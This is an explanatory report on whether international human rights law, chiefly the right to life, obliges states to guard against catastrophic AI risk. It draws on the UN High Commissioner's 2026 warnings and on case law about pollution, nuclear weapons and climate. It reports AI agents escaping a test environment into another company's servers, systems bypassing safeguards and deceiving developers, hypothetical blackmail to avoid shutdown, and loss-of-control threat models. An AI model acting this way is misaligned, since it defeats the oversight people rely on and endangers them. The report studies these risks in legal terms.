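# International human rights law and the risks of advanced AI

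## What human rights law is and which AI dangers are at issue

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules under which states owe duties to the people in their power, including foreigners, whatever domestic law permits. Governments built most of it after the Second World War, starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Its best-known subjects are torture, censorship, discrimination and unfair trials. Since the 1990s, courts have also applied it to unintended dangers, such as a chemical plant near a town, an explosion at a rubbish tip and, more recently, climate change. It is an open question whether the same law already gives states a duty to protect people from large-scale harm caused by advanced AI, up to human extinction, and what that duty would require. No human rights court appears to have ruled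 on it. Lawyers who argue for such a duty reason by analogy from cases on industrial accidents, pollution, nuclear weapons and climate change, though some of these analogies are much better than others.

### The High Commissioner's warnings of 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is the organisation's most senior human rights official. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council, a political body of 47 states, that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". He said AI was "too powerful" if it escaped its testing environment or blackmailed its developers to prevent a shutdown. Katanich, in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, takes this partly as a reference to an incident that came to light in July, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a supposedly controlled environment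 and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Türk asked the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, and he also wanted independent verification.

He did not explain what the existential risk was. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* cites a spokeswoman for his office, who spoke of failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Such disruption would be serious, but much less severe than extinction.

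A week later, on 14 September, Türk sent states and AI companies an open letter titled *To protect human rights now and into the future, we must govern AI urgently*. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* describes the letter's demands in detail. Türk wanted states that host the leading companies to require that independent experts verify what AI agents can do, with access to the models, documentation and testing environments. He also wanted those states to make human rights due diligence (a company's continuing check on the harm its activities may do to people) compulsory, oblige companies to report serious incidents, and empower an independent body to investigate them immediately. He said AI systems should have no legal personality, so that identifiable humans stay responsible for what the systems do. He asked the companies to strengthen automated monitoring of their models, share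 what they learn from accidents, and limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI) until research has made it safe.

Türk's emphasis was different in February. When UN News asked him at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi for the biggest human rights risks from the rapid expansion of AI, he named inequity first, then bias and discrimination. Sharma (2026), in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, also records his comparison with Frankenstein's monster, "something that you don't control anymore". His example, however, was hate speech against the Rohingya on social media in Myanmar, a case of people misusing a product whose makers had not thought about the consequences. His spokeswoman pointed to the July incident, which probably explains much of the change. He also kept his earlier concerns, insisting in the September letter that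 harm from AI is "not hypothetical" and pointing to discrimination, surveillance and the automation of essential services that leaves marginalised people further behind.

According to the letter, host states have a "particular obligation" to make the companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable if they do not. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes this phrase, along with Türk's view that unchecked AI development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. Neither that account nor The Tribune's mentions a treaty article as the basis for the obligation. The High Commissioner's office had already discussed states' duties at more length in a report of 18 June 2026, which the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* describes as a study of those duties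 over the whole life of an AI system.

No state or company is known to have published a reply to the letter. Two days before Türk sent it, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay proposing that the industry pace its own progress, and most of the public reaction that week was to the essay. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* reports that Donald Trump and senior Republicans opposed the proposal, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed it as a tactic to preserve American technological superiority. Türk welcomed it but thought self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". At a summit in Geneva on 19 November, he said again that he had written to the companies. The AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, mentions no answer from them.

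### How human rights law binds states

A letter from High Commissioner Türk creates no legal duty, though he can remind states of obligations they already have. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he called for governance "grounded in international human rights law".

States' human rights duties come mostly from treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but has not yet taken on the duties in it. On ratifying, a state may enter reservations, which exclude or alter particular provisions as far as the treaty's purpose allows. Because human rights treaties impose duties for the benefit of individuals, a government may not mistreat people on the ground that another government does so too. In an ordinary trade agreement, by contrast, one party's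 serious breach may entitle the others to suspend their own performance.

Legal arguments about AI and human rights rely mostly on two treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) dates from 1966 and has more than 170 parties. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) dates from 1950 and binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Both treaties contain the right to life, in Article 6 of the ICCPR and Article 2 of the ECHR. This is the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life, and it also obliges states to protect life.

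The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, interprets the ICCPR. It examines states' periodic reports and decides complaints from individuals against states that have agreed to this procedure. It is separate from the Human Rights Council that Türk addressed, which is made up of governments. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets the ECHR.

Human rights law includes custom as well as treaties. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The rule binds even states that never signed a treaty, except those that persistently objected while it was forming. The Human Rights Committee counts the ban on arbitrary killing as custom. A claim about AI would usually need a further rule, that states must regulate private companies whose products might kill people, and it is much less settled whether custom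 includes that rule.

Courts and committees then interpret the rules, and their interpretations differ in legal force. A state that loses a case at the Strasbourg court must comply with the judgment, and a committee of governments supervises its compliance. Other member states use the court's reasoning to predict how it would treat them. A general comment is a treaty body's published interpretation of its treaty, which is authoritative but not binding in itself. The Human Rights Committee's general comment 36, of 2018, covers the right to life. States sometimes dispute such texts, though the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held in the Diallo case in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a state or an institution, so it has no losing party and no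 order to enforce. The International Court of Justice gave one on nuclear weapons in 1996 and another on climate change in 2025. Much of the case for a duty concerning AI draws on general comments and advisory opinions, so governments have room to contest it.

Türk identifies China and the United States as the leaders in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The treaties also give individuals the least recourse in these two countries.

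| | United States | China | United Kingdom | The 27 EU states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR (includes the right to life) | Party since 1992 | Signed in 1998, no ratification | Party since 1976 | All are parties |
| Individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee | No | No | No | Yes, against all 27 |
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (health, food, work) | Signed in 1977, no ratification | Party since 2001 | Party since 1976 | All are parties |
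| Individual complaints under that covenant | No | No | No | Against some |
| ECHR, with individual applications to the Strasbourg court | Not open to it | Not open to it | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries need qualification. The United States declared on ratifying the ICCPR that its main provisions are not self-executing, so a person cannot rely on them directly in an American court. The United States does face petitions before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but these rest on a 1948 declaration that it considers non-binding. The ICCPR continues to apply in Hong Kong and Macao, although mainland China has never ratified it. The United Kingdom accepts individual complaints under the UN treaties on discrimination against women and on disability, but neither treaty is an obvious basis for a claim about AI catastrophe. The European Union itself is not a party to the ECHR, although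 all its members are.

### Negative and positive obligations

A state that is party to one of these treaties has two kinds of duties. Its negative obligation is not to violate a right through its own acts. For example, a police officer may not shoot an unarmed shoplifter who runs away. Its positive obligation is to protect people, including from private companies and accidents. For example, it must have fire-safety rules and send inspectors to enforce them at privately owned nightclubs, even though no official intends to harm the guests.

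The standard for positive obligations is due diligence, which requires reasonable care but not success, so a fire in the nightclub does not by itself prove that the state broke its duty. A court would ask what the authorities knew or should have known about the exit, and what they did about it.

Negative obligations apply when the state itself uses AI, for instance when an army lets software select targets. But private companies build most frontier AI, so most of the argument concerns positive obligations. Türk's "particular obligation" on host states is a positive one, because he asks governments to supervise someone else's conduct.

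### The dangers

Discussions of AI risk range from unfair credit scoring to human extinction. This report covers the dangers that could harm people on a very large scale, four of which come up repeatedly.

Deliberate misuse is the easiest danger to fit into existing law, because it has a human wrongdoer and human rights courts have long experience of asking whether a state did enough to stop one. A person, group or government might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, for example, or to attack computer networks. According to Newsbeast, Türk wrote that AI is already increasing the pace and scale of armed conflict and weakening the safeguards against the development of weapons of mass destruction. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had expressed a related concern at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July,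 about powerful AI chips that companies design for civilian use but that end up on the battlefield.

Critical infrastructure can fail without any wrongdoer. The main concern is AI agents, which turn a goal into a series of actions and carry them out with little or no human supervision. If agents run part of a power grid or a payment network and make the same mistake everywhere at once, whole populations could be left without drinking water, heating or financial services, an outcome Türk described in his letter. This is the danger closest to an industrial accident. In practice it may be hard to tell from misuse, and Türk allowed for both in November, when he said that AI might one day cut off a country's infrastructure "either on its own or in the wrong hands".

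Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and that they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Türk believes that recent events show the beginnings of this. According to The Tribune, he wrote that advanced systems have bypassed safeguards, used deception and pursued objectives in ways their developers did not anticipate. Some people in the industry go much further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic six days before the letter, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His statement is testimony about what insiders think and does not establish how well the evidence supports them. An agent that nobody can stop is a large step beyond one that breaks into a server, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is about that step.

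The last danger is that people could gradually lose political control as AI systems take over more of the work of companies, armies and administrations. Governments have historically needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over them. If AI does this work and a few owners supply the AI, elections may continue while their results matter less and less. Türk raises a related concern when he complains of a democratic deficit. In his November speech he said that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and he asked of the chances of civilisational collapse, "who decides what chances we take?" He was speaking of concentrated human power, but in the more worrying version even the owners eventually lose control of decisions. It is hard to base a human rights claim on either version, because nobody need die and it would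 be difficult to say when a violation occurred.

Any of the four could produce a catastrophe, but only some versions would be existential. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that kills or disables people on a very large scale. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. A worldwide tyranny that AI made impossible to overthrow could be existential even if it killed comparatively few people. Türk uses the word more loosely. In the letter he wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", where "existential" seems to mean little more than "very grave".

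After a catastrophe, survivors and relatives can bring a case, and a court can order compensation and an investigation, as courts have done after explosions and floods. Extinction would leave no one to bring or hear a case, so human rights law can deal with it only beforehand, while the harm is still a prediction.

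## Which rights an AI catastrophe would violate

A claimant under human rights law must name the right at stake. That choice determines which states she can proceed against and what she has to prove. The right to life is the natural choice for a danger that could kill millions of people. But Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, found that the literature on AI and human rights mostly concerns subjects such as privacy, free expression and discrimination, and that it contained no in-depth research on the right to life.

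### The right to life

Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, compare how the main treaties word the right. The differences that matter for AI are these:

| | What it forbids | Does it say that the law must protect life? | Can a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, Article 6 | "Arbitrary" deprivation of life | Yes | No |
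| ECHR, Article 2 | "Intentional" deprivation of life, with exceptions such as force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone | Yes | Only for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| American Convention on Human Rights, Article 4 | "Arbitrary" deprivation of life | Yes | No |
| African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, Article 4 | "Arbitrary" deprivation of life | No | The Charter has no clause that allows it |

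Article 2 of the ECHR opens by requiring the law to protect everyone's right to life, and the Strasbourg court has based the positive obligation to protect life on that sentence. It therefore matters little in practice that the article's ban on "intentional" killing seems a poor fit for accidents, or for an AI system that kills people against its developers' wishes. The African Charter has no sentence requiring the law to protect life, but the commission that monitors it has interpreted it as imposing that duty.

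Of the four treaties, only the ICCPR binds the United States, which signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it. None of the four binds China. Much therefore depends on how one reads Article 6 of the ICCPR. The UN Human Rights Committee gave the fullest reading in its *General comment No. 36* (2018). In paragraph 2, the Committee calls life the "supreme right" because people need it to enjoy any other. In paragraph 3, it rejects a narrow interpretation, saying that a state can violate the right by failing to act as well as by acting, and that people have a right to "a life with dignity" as well as to survival.

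Paragraph 26 goes furthest, extending the duty to protect life to general conditions in society that may threaten it, such as industrial accidents, environmental damage, malaria and widespread hunger. States should, where necessary, make sure that people can get food, water, health care and electricity without delay. They should also have plans for disasters such as "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". The Committee adopted this text four years before the release of ChatGPT, but the cyberattack example is close to the infrastructure failure that Türk described in his September letter.

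A government could answer that the Committee chose a weak verb in paragraph 26, where states "should" take these measures, while under paragraph 21 they "are obliged" to protect people from murderers and armed groups. It could also point out that most of the conditions in paragraph 26 kill people every year, which nobody can yet say of runaway AI. This second objection is about evidence and does not show that the right excludes AI.

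### When the state builds or uses the AI

If a defence ministry trained its own model and the model went on to kill people, the state's negative obligation not to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily would apply. A killing that breaks domestic or international law is normally arbitrary, but the UN Human Rights Committee holds that a killing can comply with domestic law and still be arbitrary if it is unjust, unnecessary or out of proportion to its purpose. The Committee also mentions "lack of predictability". This seems to refer to the law, which people must be able to foresee, rather than to a machine's behaviour, though claimants may want to cite it against AI systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

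Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, apply this test to extinction in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They argue that no purpose of AI development, whether medical research or national defence, could justify losing control of the technology and ending humanity, because extinction is inherently disproportionate. They conclude that states must design their AI to respect the right to life. They accept that engineers may be unable to achieve this, in which case they say states must ask whether their AI programmes are compatible with the right at all.

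This is surely correct about the outcome, but a ministry that trains a model accepts some risk of extinction, perhaps a very small one, in return for benefits, rather than choosing extinction. A court would have to decide how large a risk is disproportionate, and the ban on arbitrary killing gives little guidance on that. Druzin and colleagues themselves base most of their case on the positive obligation.

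In the general comment, the Committee addresses AI directly only when discussing autonomous weapons, which select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Under paragraph 65, states that study, develop, buy or use any weapon must always consider its effect on the right to life. They should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with Article 6. Gomes Beirão and Wouters point out that this is not a ban. It does, however, put the burden on the state to prove that the weapon is lawful before using it.

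Some scholars doubt that a state could easily use autonomous weapons without violating the right to life, which prohibits arbitrary killing. Outside war, police may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat. A machine would have to judge within moments whether a particular person intends to kill, using general instructions that someone wrote in advance. Some scholars conclude that a human must take part in every use of force. The standard is looser in armed conflict, where killing that complies with the laws of war is generally not arbitrary. According to Sancin, supporters of the weapons argue that machines might kill fewer people because they lack the emotion and fatigue that make soldiers reckless.

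People worried about catastrophic risk would like to extend the burden of proof in paragraph 65 to every sufficiently dangerous AI system. The paragraph covers "means or methods of warfare" as well as weapons, which gives some support for applying it when an army uses a model to attack computer networks. Nothing in the text supports applying it when a civilian ministry develops a general-purpose model.

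### When a company builds the AI

If a company had trained the same model, the ban on arbitrary killing would not apply to that company. Druzin and colleagues accept that companies have no obligations under current international human rights law, so only the state's positive obligation covers the danger. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states must adopt laws or other measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private entities. It lists private hospitals, transport companies and security firms among the businesses that need "continuous supervision". AI developers are not on the list, but nothing in the Committee's paragraph suggests that the list is complete.

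This claim is harder to prove, because the claimant has to identify something the state failed to do, and the state can reply that the measure would have imposed a disproportionate burden. But she need not show that any person caused the deaths or wanted them. As Druzin and colleagues point out, the Strasbourg court has applied the positive obligation to a natural disaster, and the Committee counts diseases among the threats to life. The same principle would cover a model that had escaped everyone's control.

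Governments buy much of their AI from companies, so it will sometimes be unclear which obligation applies. Under the general comment, a state that authorises a private body to use potentially lethal force remains responsible for what that body does. An army therefore could not avoid Article 6 by hiring a contractor to run its targeting system. But a government would hardly become responsible for a laboratory's actions just by subsidising it or buying its chatbot for office work.

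### The precedent of nuclear weapons

The UN Human Rights Committee has dealt with a threat to the whole species before, in *General Comment 14* (1984), seven short paragraphs on nuclear weapons. The Committee counted the design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment of these weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life, and noted that they might be used through "human or mechanical error or failure". It said that all states, including those not party to the ICCPR, should prohibit nuclear weapons and recognise even their possession as a crime against humanity.

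So the Committee was willing to treat a technology as a threat to the right to life because of what it might do in future, even by accident. Advocates of a duty concerning AI need this step in their argument. But the comment is more an appeal than a legal finding. The Committee said what the law on nuclear weapons should be, not that states possessing them were already violating Article 6.

The Human Rights Committee returned to the subject when it rewrote its interpretation of the right to life. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2016) summarises a debate on a draft paragraph declaring weapons of mass destruction incompatible with the right. According to Sanders-Zakre, in *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, several nuclear-armed states argued that such weapons were outside the scope of the ICCPR altogether. The United States also objected more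 generally to filling gaps in a treaty by interpretation. It argued that the parties should amend the treaty instead, and that each state decides for itself whether to accept new obligations. IALANA (2019), an association of lawyers who oppose nuclear weapons, replies that the ICCPR authorises the Committee to issue general comments. It does, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the power to interpret a treaty doesn't include the power to add duties to it. The United States could use the same argument against a duty to regulate AI.

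The Committee adopted the paragraph anyway, as paragraph 66, finding the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and possibly criminal. States must also refrain from developing and acquiring such weapons, destroy their stockpiles, guard against accidental use, and prevent non-state actors from obtaining them. But they must do all this "in accordance with their international obligations", which a nuclear-armed state can read as limiting its duties to those it has already accepted in disarmament treaties.

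Ware reports in *The Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons Violates the Right to Life* that the Committee also declined to require support for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Ware, a disarmament campaigner, regards the 2018 text as a significant step forward from the 1984 one. This seems right for threats and use, but the Committee retreated somewhat on possession. The International Court of Justice was even more cautious in its 1996 opinion. It held that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary, and it could not say whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

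None of this has had much visible effect on the nuclear-armed states. All nine still have their arsenals, although eight are parties to the ICCPR. China is the exception; North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, but the UN still counts it as a party. None of the nine has joined the 2017 treaty. Campaigners have used the general comment to put pressure on governments. Nuclear Abolition (2021) lists challenges to the policies of Canada, France, Iceland, North Korea, Russia and the United States, and the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's submission *France, Nuclear Weapons Policy, and the Right to Life* relies on the comment. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, still describes the older Non-Proliferation Treaty as the foundation for disarmament.

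The precedent therefore helps show what the right to life covers, but it also suggests that powerful states might not comply. The Committee's 1984 position on possessing nuclear weapons would be hard to apply to frontier AI. Nuclear weapons exist to destroy and belong to governments, while most frontier AI belongs to companies and has many peaceful uses, some of which save lives. People also have a right to benefit from science.

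Deliberate misuse of AI, however, may fall under paragraph 66 without any analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. States already have to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. If a company released a model that could guide a terrorist group through producing a pathogen, a government that ignored the model would be neglecting one way the group could obtain such a weapon.

### Harm short of death

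The UN Human Rights Committee defines deprivation of life as harm that ends a life, so injury alone does not qualify. A state may violate Article 6 by exposing people to a threat that never kills them, but the threat must be to their lives. Claims about lesser harms must rely on another right.

If AI agents brought down a power grid or a water system, a victim could rely on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Article 11 protects the right to food and Article 12 the right to health, and the committee that monitors the covenant has derived a right to water from both. The committee also holds that states must stop private companies from interfering with these rights. A victim might need to bring a different claim over the same blackout in China than in the United States because, of the two main human rights covenants, China is a party only to this one and the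 United States only to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

There is a strong case that an outage violates the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights if it lasts long enough to leave people without water or hospital treatment. The covenant allows states to realise its rights gradually, as their resources permit, but lack of money would be a poor excuse if the authorities had let AI agents run the water supply without a manual fallback. The case is weaker for a failure of the payment system, because there is no human right to banking and the claimant would have to show that people could not buy food or medicine.

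People whose surroundings have become dangerous have successfully invoked the right to private life, which is protected by Article 8 of the ECHR and Article 17 of the ICCPR. In Tătar v. Romania, a father and son complained about a gold mine near their home that used cyanide. Druzin and colleagues cite the European Court of Human Rights' finding that Romania had violated their right to private and family life by failing to assess the industrial risks seriously and inform the public. In 2022, the Human Rights Committee found that Australia's failure to protect Torres Strait Islanders from rising seas had violated their rights to private life and to their culture, but not their right to life.

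By analogy, people living near a chemical plant could complain if the state had let an unsafe AI system control the plant. The argument is weaker when a danger threatens everyone alike, because the European Court of Human Rights expects applicants to show that the danger affects them directly. For intentional injuries, such as those from an AI-assisted chemical weapons attack, the right to security of person in Article 9 of the ICCPR is probably a better basis for a claim.

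### Loss of political control

A claimant might invoke the general comment's phrase "life with dignity" to challenge a loss of political control that kills nobody, but the Committee illustrates the phrase with conditions such as hunger and homelessness and does not mention political power.

Article 25 of the ICCPR is probably the best legal basis for the concern that AI systems could displace elected government. It gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through representatives they freely choose, and to vote in genuine elections. In a 1996 general comment, the Human Rights Committee added that these representatives must in fact exercise governmental power. If ministers signed whatever AI systems recommended because nobody could check the recommendations, citizens would still be electing representatives who no longer governed.

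It is hard to tell when delegating government decisions to AI would violate Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Governments already delegate a great deal to central banks, civil servants and ordinary software, and Article 25 does not define how much is too much. Citizens might also lose much of their influence through changes outside government. No treaty guarantees that a government will go on needing its citizens' work and taxes, and if AI replaced these, citizens would lose influence but no right in Article 25. A sudden seizure of power is a much easier case, because a government that used AI surveillance and automated security forces to abolish elections would violate Article 25 through its own acts.

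Self-determination, the right of all peoples to decide their political status freely, is in Article 1 of both covenants, so unlike Article 25 it binds China. It fits best where a country's administration comes to depend on AI that a foreign government controls and can withdraw. It fits poorly with a claim that humanity as a whole has lost control to machines, because the drafters had in mind colonial rule, in which one people governs another. The Human Rights Committee does not decide individual complaints about self-determination, because the right belongs to peoples, but it may consider the right when interpreting Article 25.

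## How much evidence of danger the law requires

After choosing a right, a claimant has to show that the danger is serious enough for the state to owe her protection. Human rights bodies worded this threshold most strictly in a case about a murder that the police might have prevented, and more loosely in cases about pollution and climate change. No AI catastrophe has happened and experts disagree about whether one ever will, so the outcome of a claim could depend on which threshold applies.

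### Real and immediate risk

In the late 1980s Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became obsessed with one of his pupils, Ahmet Osman. He took the boy's name as his own and hinted to education officials that he might carry out a massacre. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed the boy's father.

In Osman v United Kingdom (1998), the Osman family argued that the police had had enough warning to stop the man who attacked them. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes and did not take reasonable steps to avert it. The family lost on this point because the Court found no moment at which the police should have known that the Osmans were in such danger. The Court set a demanding test partly because the police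 cannot respond to every possible threat, and partly because acting on mere suspicion may violate the suspect's rights.

The Osman test would suit a case in which detectives learned that a particular group was using an AI model to plan an attack on a particular target. It would exclude nearly every claim about loss of control over AI, because nobody could name the victims or say that the danger was immediate.

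In Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland (1997), people who lived near the Mühleberg nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its operating licence. The Court found that they had not shown a danger that was specific and imminent as well as grave, and Druzin and colleagues cite the case as an example of the restrictive approach. The dispute was about the residents' right to a court hearing rather than their right to life, so the case is weaker authority on the right to life. It is still an unhelpful precedent for claims about AI risk, because the residents also feared an enormous accident that had not yet happened.

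### A risk to a whole population

The European Court of Human Rights has since accepted a danger much less specific to individuals, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case concerned the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), ninety municipalities around Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million inhabitants. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there, some of it hazardous. The authorities had known of the dumping since at least the early 1990s. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary commission how systematic it was, and his statements remained a state secret until 2013. Officials found about 980 illegal tips between 2000 and 2002. In 1996 a parliamentary commission had reported rising cancer rates, and medical studies in 2004 found raised cancer mortality in the affected areas but did not establish that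 the waste caused it.

Italy's main defence was that nobody had proved a causal link between the pollution and any particular applicant's disease. The Court held that the applicants did not need to prove one. It accepted in paragraph 390 that the risk to life was "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable", and found that Italy had violated Article 2 by failing to deal with the problem diligently. According to Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the Court's case law, this was the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life.

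In paragraph 377, the Court kept the requirement of a "real and imminent" risk. It explained that a risk is real if it is a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, and imminent if the threat is close in both place and time. The applicants met this requirement because they had lived for years in municipalities that the state itself had listed as polluted, where they could not avoid the danger. The Court did not present the words in paragraph 390 as a new and easier test for threats to whole populations. It thus relaxed what applicants have to prove about the source of their illness more than it relaxed the threshold itself.

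The Court's reasoning about missing knowledge would be the most helpful part of the judgment for a claimant in a case about AI. The early studies had not shown a definite link between waste and disease, but the Court thought they raised "credible prima facie concerns" that called for urgent research, which Italy was slow to do. The Court held that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular person did not remove the duty to protect life, because an important part of that duty is to find out how large the risk is. Otherwise a government could escape the duty by failing to investigate. By the same reasoning, a state that hosted frontier AI companies and never examined their models could hardly defend itself by saying the danger was unproven.

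Loss of control over AI is a very different case, however, because experts disagree about whether there is a general risk at all. Italy did not seriously contest that dioxins and heavy metals endanger health, or that criminals had dumped hazardous waste in the region. It was uncertain how much harm the pollution had done to particular people, but the Court stressed that the general risk "had been known for a long time". The judgment is therefore more useful for AI dangers of a familiar kind, such as faulty automated controls in a city's water supply.

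### Reasonably foreseeable threats

The UN Human Rights Committee's wording is looser. Paragraph 7 of its general comment 36 extends the duty to protect life to "reasonably foreseeable threats" that can result in loss of life, and does not mention imminence. In Portillo Cáceres v Paraguay (2019), the Committee applied this standard to large farms that sprayed toxic chemicals around a rural community. Residents fell ill and one man died. The Committee found a violation because the threat was reasonably foreseeable and Paraguay had not enforced its own rules on spraying.

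This standard seems to suit AI much better than the one in Osman. But the Committee has been stricter about harm that is still years away.

Ioane Teitiota came from Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific island state. The UN Human Rights Committee (2020) records that New Zealand rejected his application for refugee status and removed him in September 2015. He complained of contaminated drinking water, precarious living conditions and increasingly violent disputes over land, according to the ELENA Forum's *Human Rights Committee views on the alleged risk to right to life*.

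The Committee accepted that rising seas would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable. As Climate Case Chart's *UN Human Rights Committee Views Adopted on Teitiota Communication* explains, it also thought that life in a country facing submersion might become incompatible with the right to a life with dignity before the sea covered the land. It nevertheless found no violation, because Teitiota had not shown that he faced life-threatening conditions and Kiribati still had 10 to 15 years to act to protect its people. Two members dissented. According to InforMEA, an online portal on environmental law, one argued that "potable" water is not necessarily safe to drink, and the other that the majority had placed an unreasonable burden of proof on Teitiota.

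In Billy v Australia (2022), the claimants still lived on the land at risk, four small islands in the Torres Strait. Australia argued that harm that might develop slowly in the future was not a violation now. It also argued that no single state could control climate change, so it would be perverse to impose a duty that Australia could not hope to fulfil. The UN Human Rights Committee did not accept this as a reason to refuse to hear the case, noting that Australia had itself produced large amounts of greenhouse gases. Governments could make the same objection about AI, since companies abroad would continue whatever one state did. To have their case heard, the islanders had to show only that the risk was "more than a theoretical possibility", and they succeeded because flooding and erosion had already affected them.

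They won on private life and culture but lost on the right to life. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the Committee found no "real and reasonably foreseeable risk" to their lives. The Committee listed measures Australia was already taking to protect the islands, and reasoned that the 10 to 15 years before the islands might become uninhabitable left time to do more.

Several members disagreed in separate opinions annexed to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2022). Three of them objected that the majority had taken its standard from Teitiota. This is a good objection, because the islanders were asking their own government to protect them at home, while Teitiota was about deportation, where the Committee sets a high threshold and usually defers to national authorities on the facts.

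Druzin and colleagues cite Billy to show that a threat need not be imminent. The Committee did consider harm 10 to 15 years ahead, but it rejected the claim under Article 6 partly because the harm was that far off, which Druzin and colleagues do not mention. The case is therefore evidence against their view on timing.

A claimant could still try to distinguish AI from rising seas. The remaining years mattered in both decisions because governments could use them to protect people. If developers suddenly lost control of an AI system, the time for useful action might end then, perhaps long before anyone died, so an estimate of when people will die would be a poor guide to how long governments have to act. Australia was also able to point to protective measures already under way, and a government doing nothing about AI could not rely on the Australian decision in the same way.

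### The precautionary principle

In environmental law, the precautionary principle covers dangers that scientists cannot yet confirm. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not specify which measures they must take. The declaration is not a treaty, but several treaties contain similar wording, including the UN climate convention of the same year.

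Human rights bodies have borrowed the precautionary principle. In Tătar v Romania (2009), the gold-mine case, the applicants could not prove that the mine's cyanide was responsible for the son's asthma. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation anyway and stressed the importance of the principle (paragraph 120). The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was more direct in advisory opinion OC-23/17 (2017). It said that states must act in keeping with the principle to protect the right to life where environmental damage may be serious and irreversible. The UN Human Rights Committee mentions a "precautionary approach" in paragraph 62 of general comment 36, but says only that states should pay due regard to it.

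Neither the opinion nor the general comment is binding in itself, and the violation in Tătar was of the right to private life. Cannavacciuolo, which cites Tătar, has now brought precaution into a binding judgment on the right to life. But all four texts are about the environment.

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds every state, whatever treaties the state has signed. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has given the most support to the view that it does. In 2011 its seabed chamber advised that states sponsoring mining companies on the deep seabed must take precautions, as part of their ordinary due diligence, once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but this falls short of finding that it already is. In 2024 the full tribunal said that states must apply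 the precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. Earlier, in 2006, however, a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law.

Others think that the principle permits a government to act early but does not oblige it to. James Crawford, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, said that the principle could justify regulation where the evidence about a risk is unclear. WTO judges reasoned similarly in a 2001 dispute over asbestos, holding that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The EU's courts have sometimes gone further and required authorities to act against potential risks to health, but they were applying EU law.

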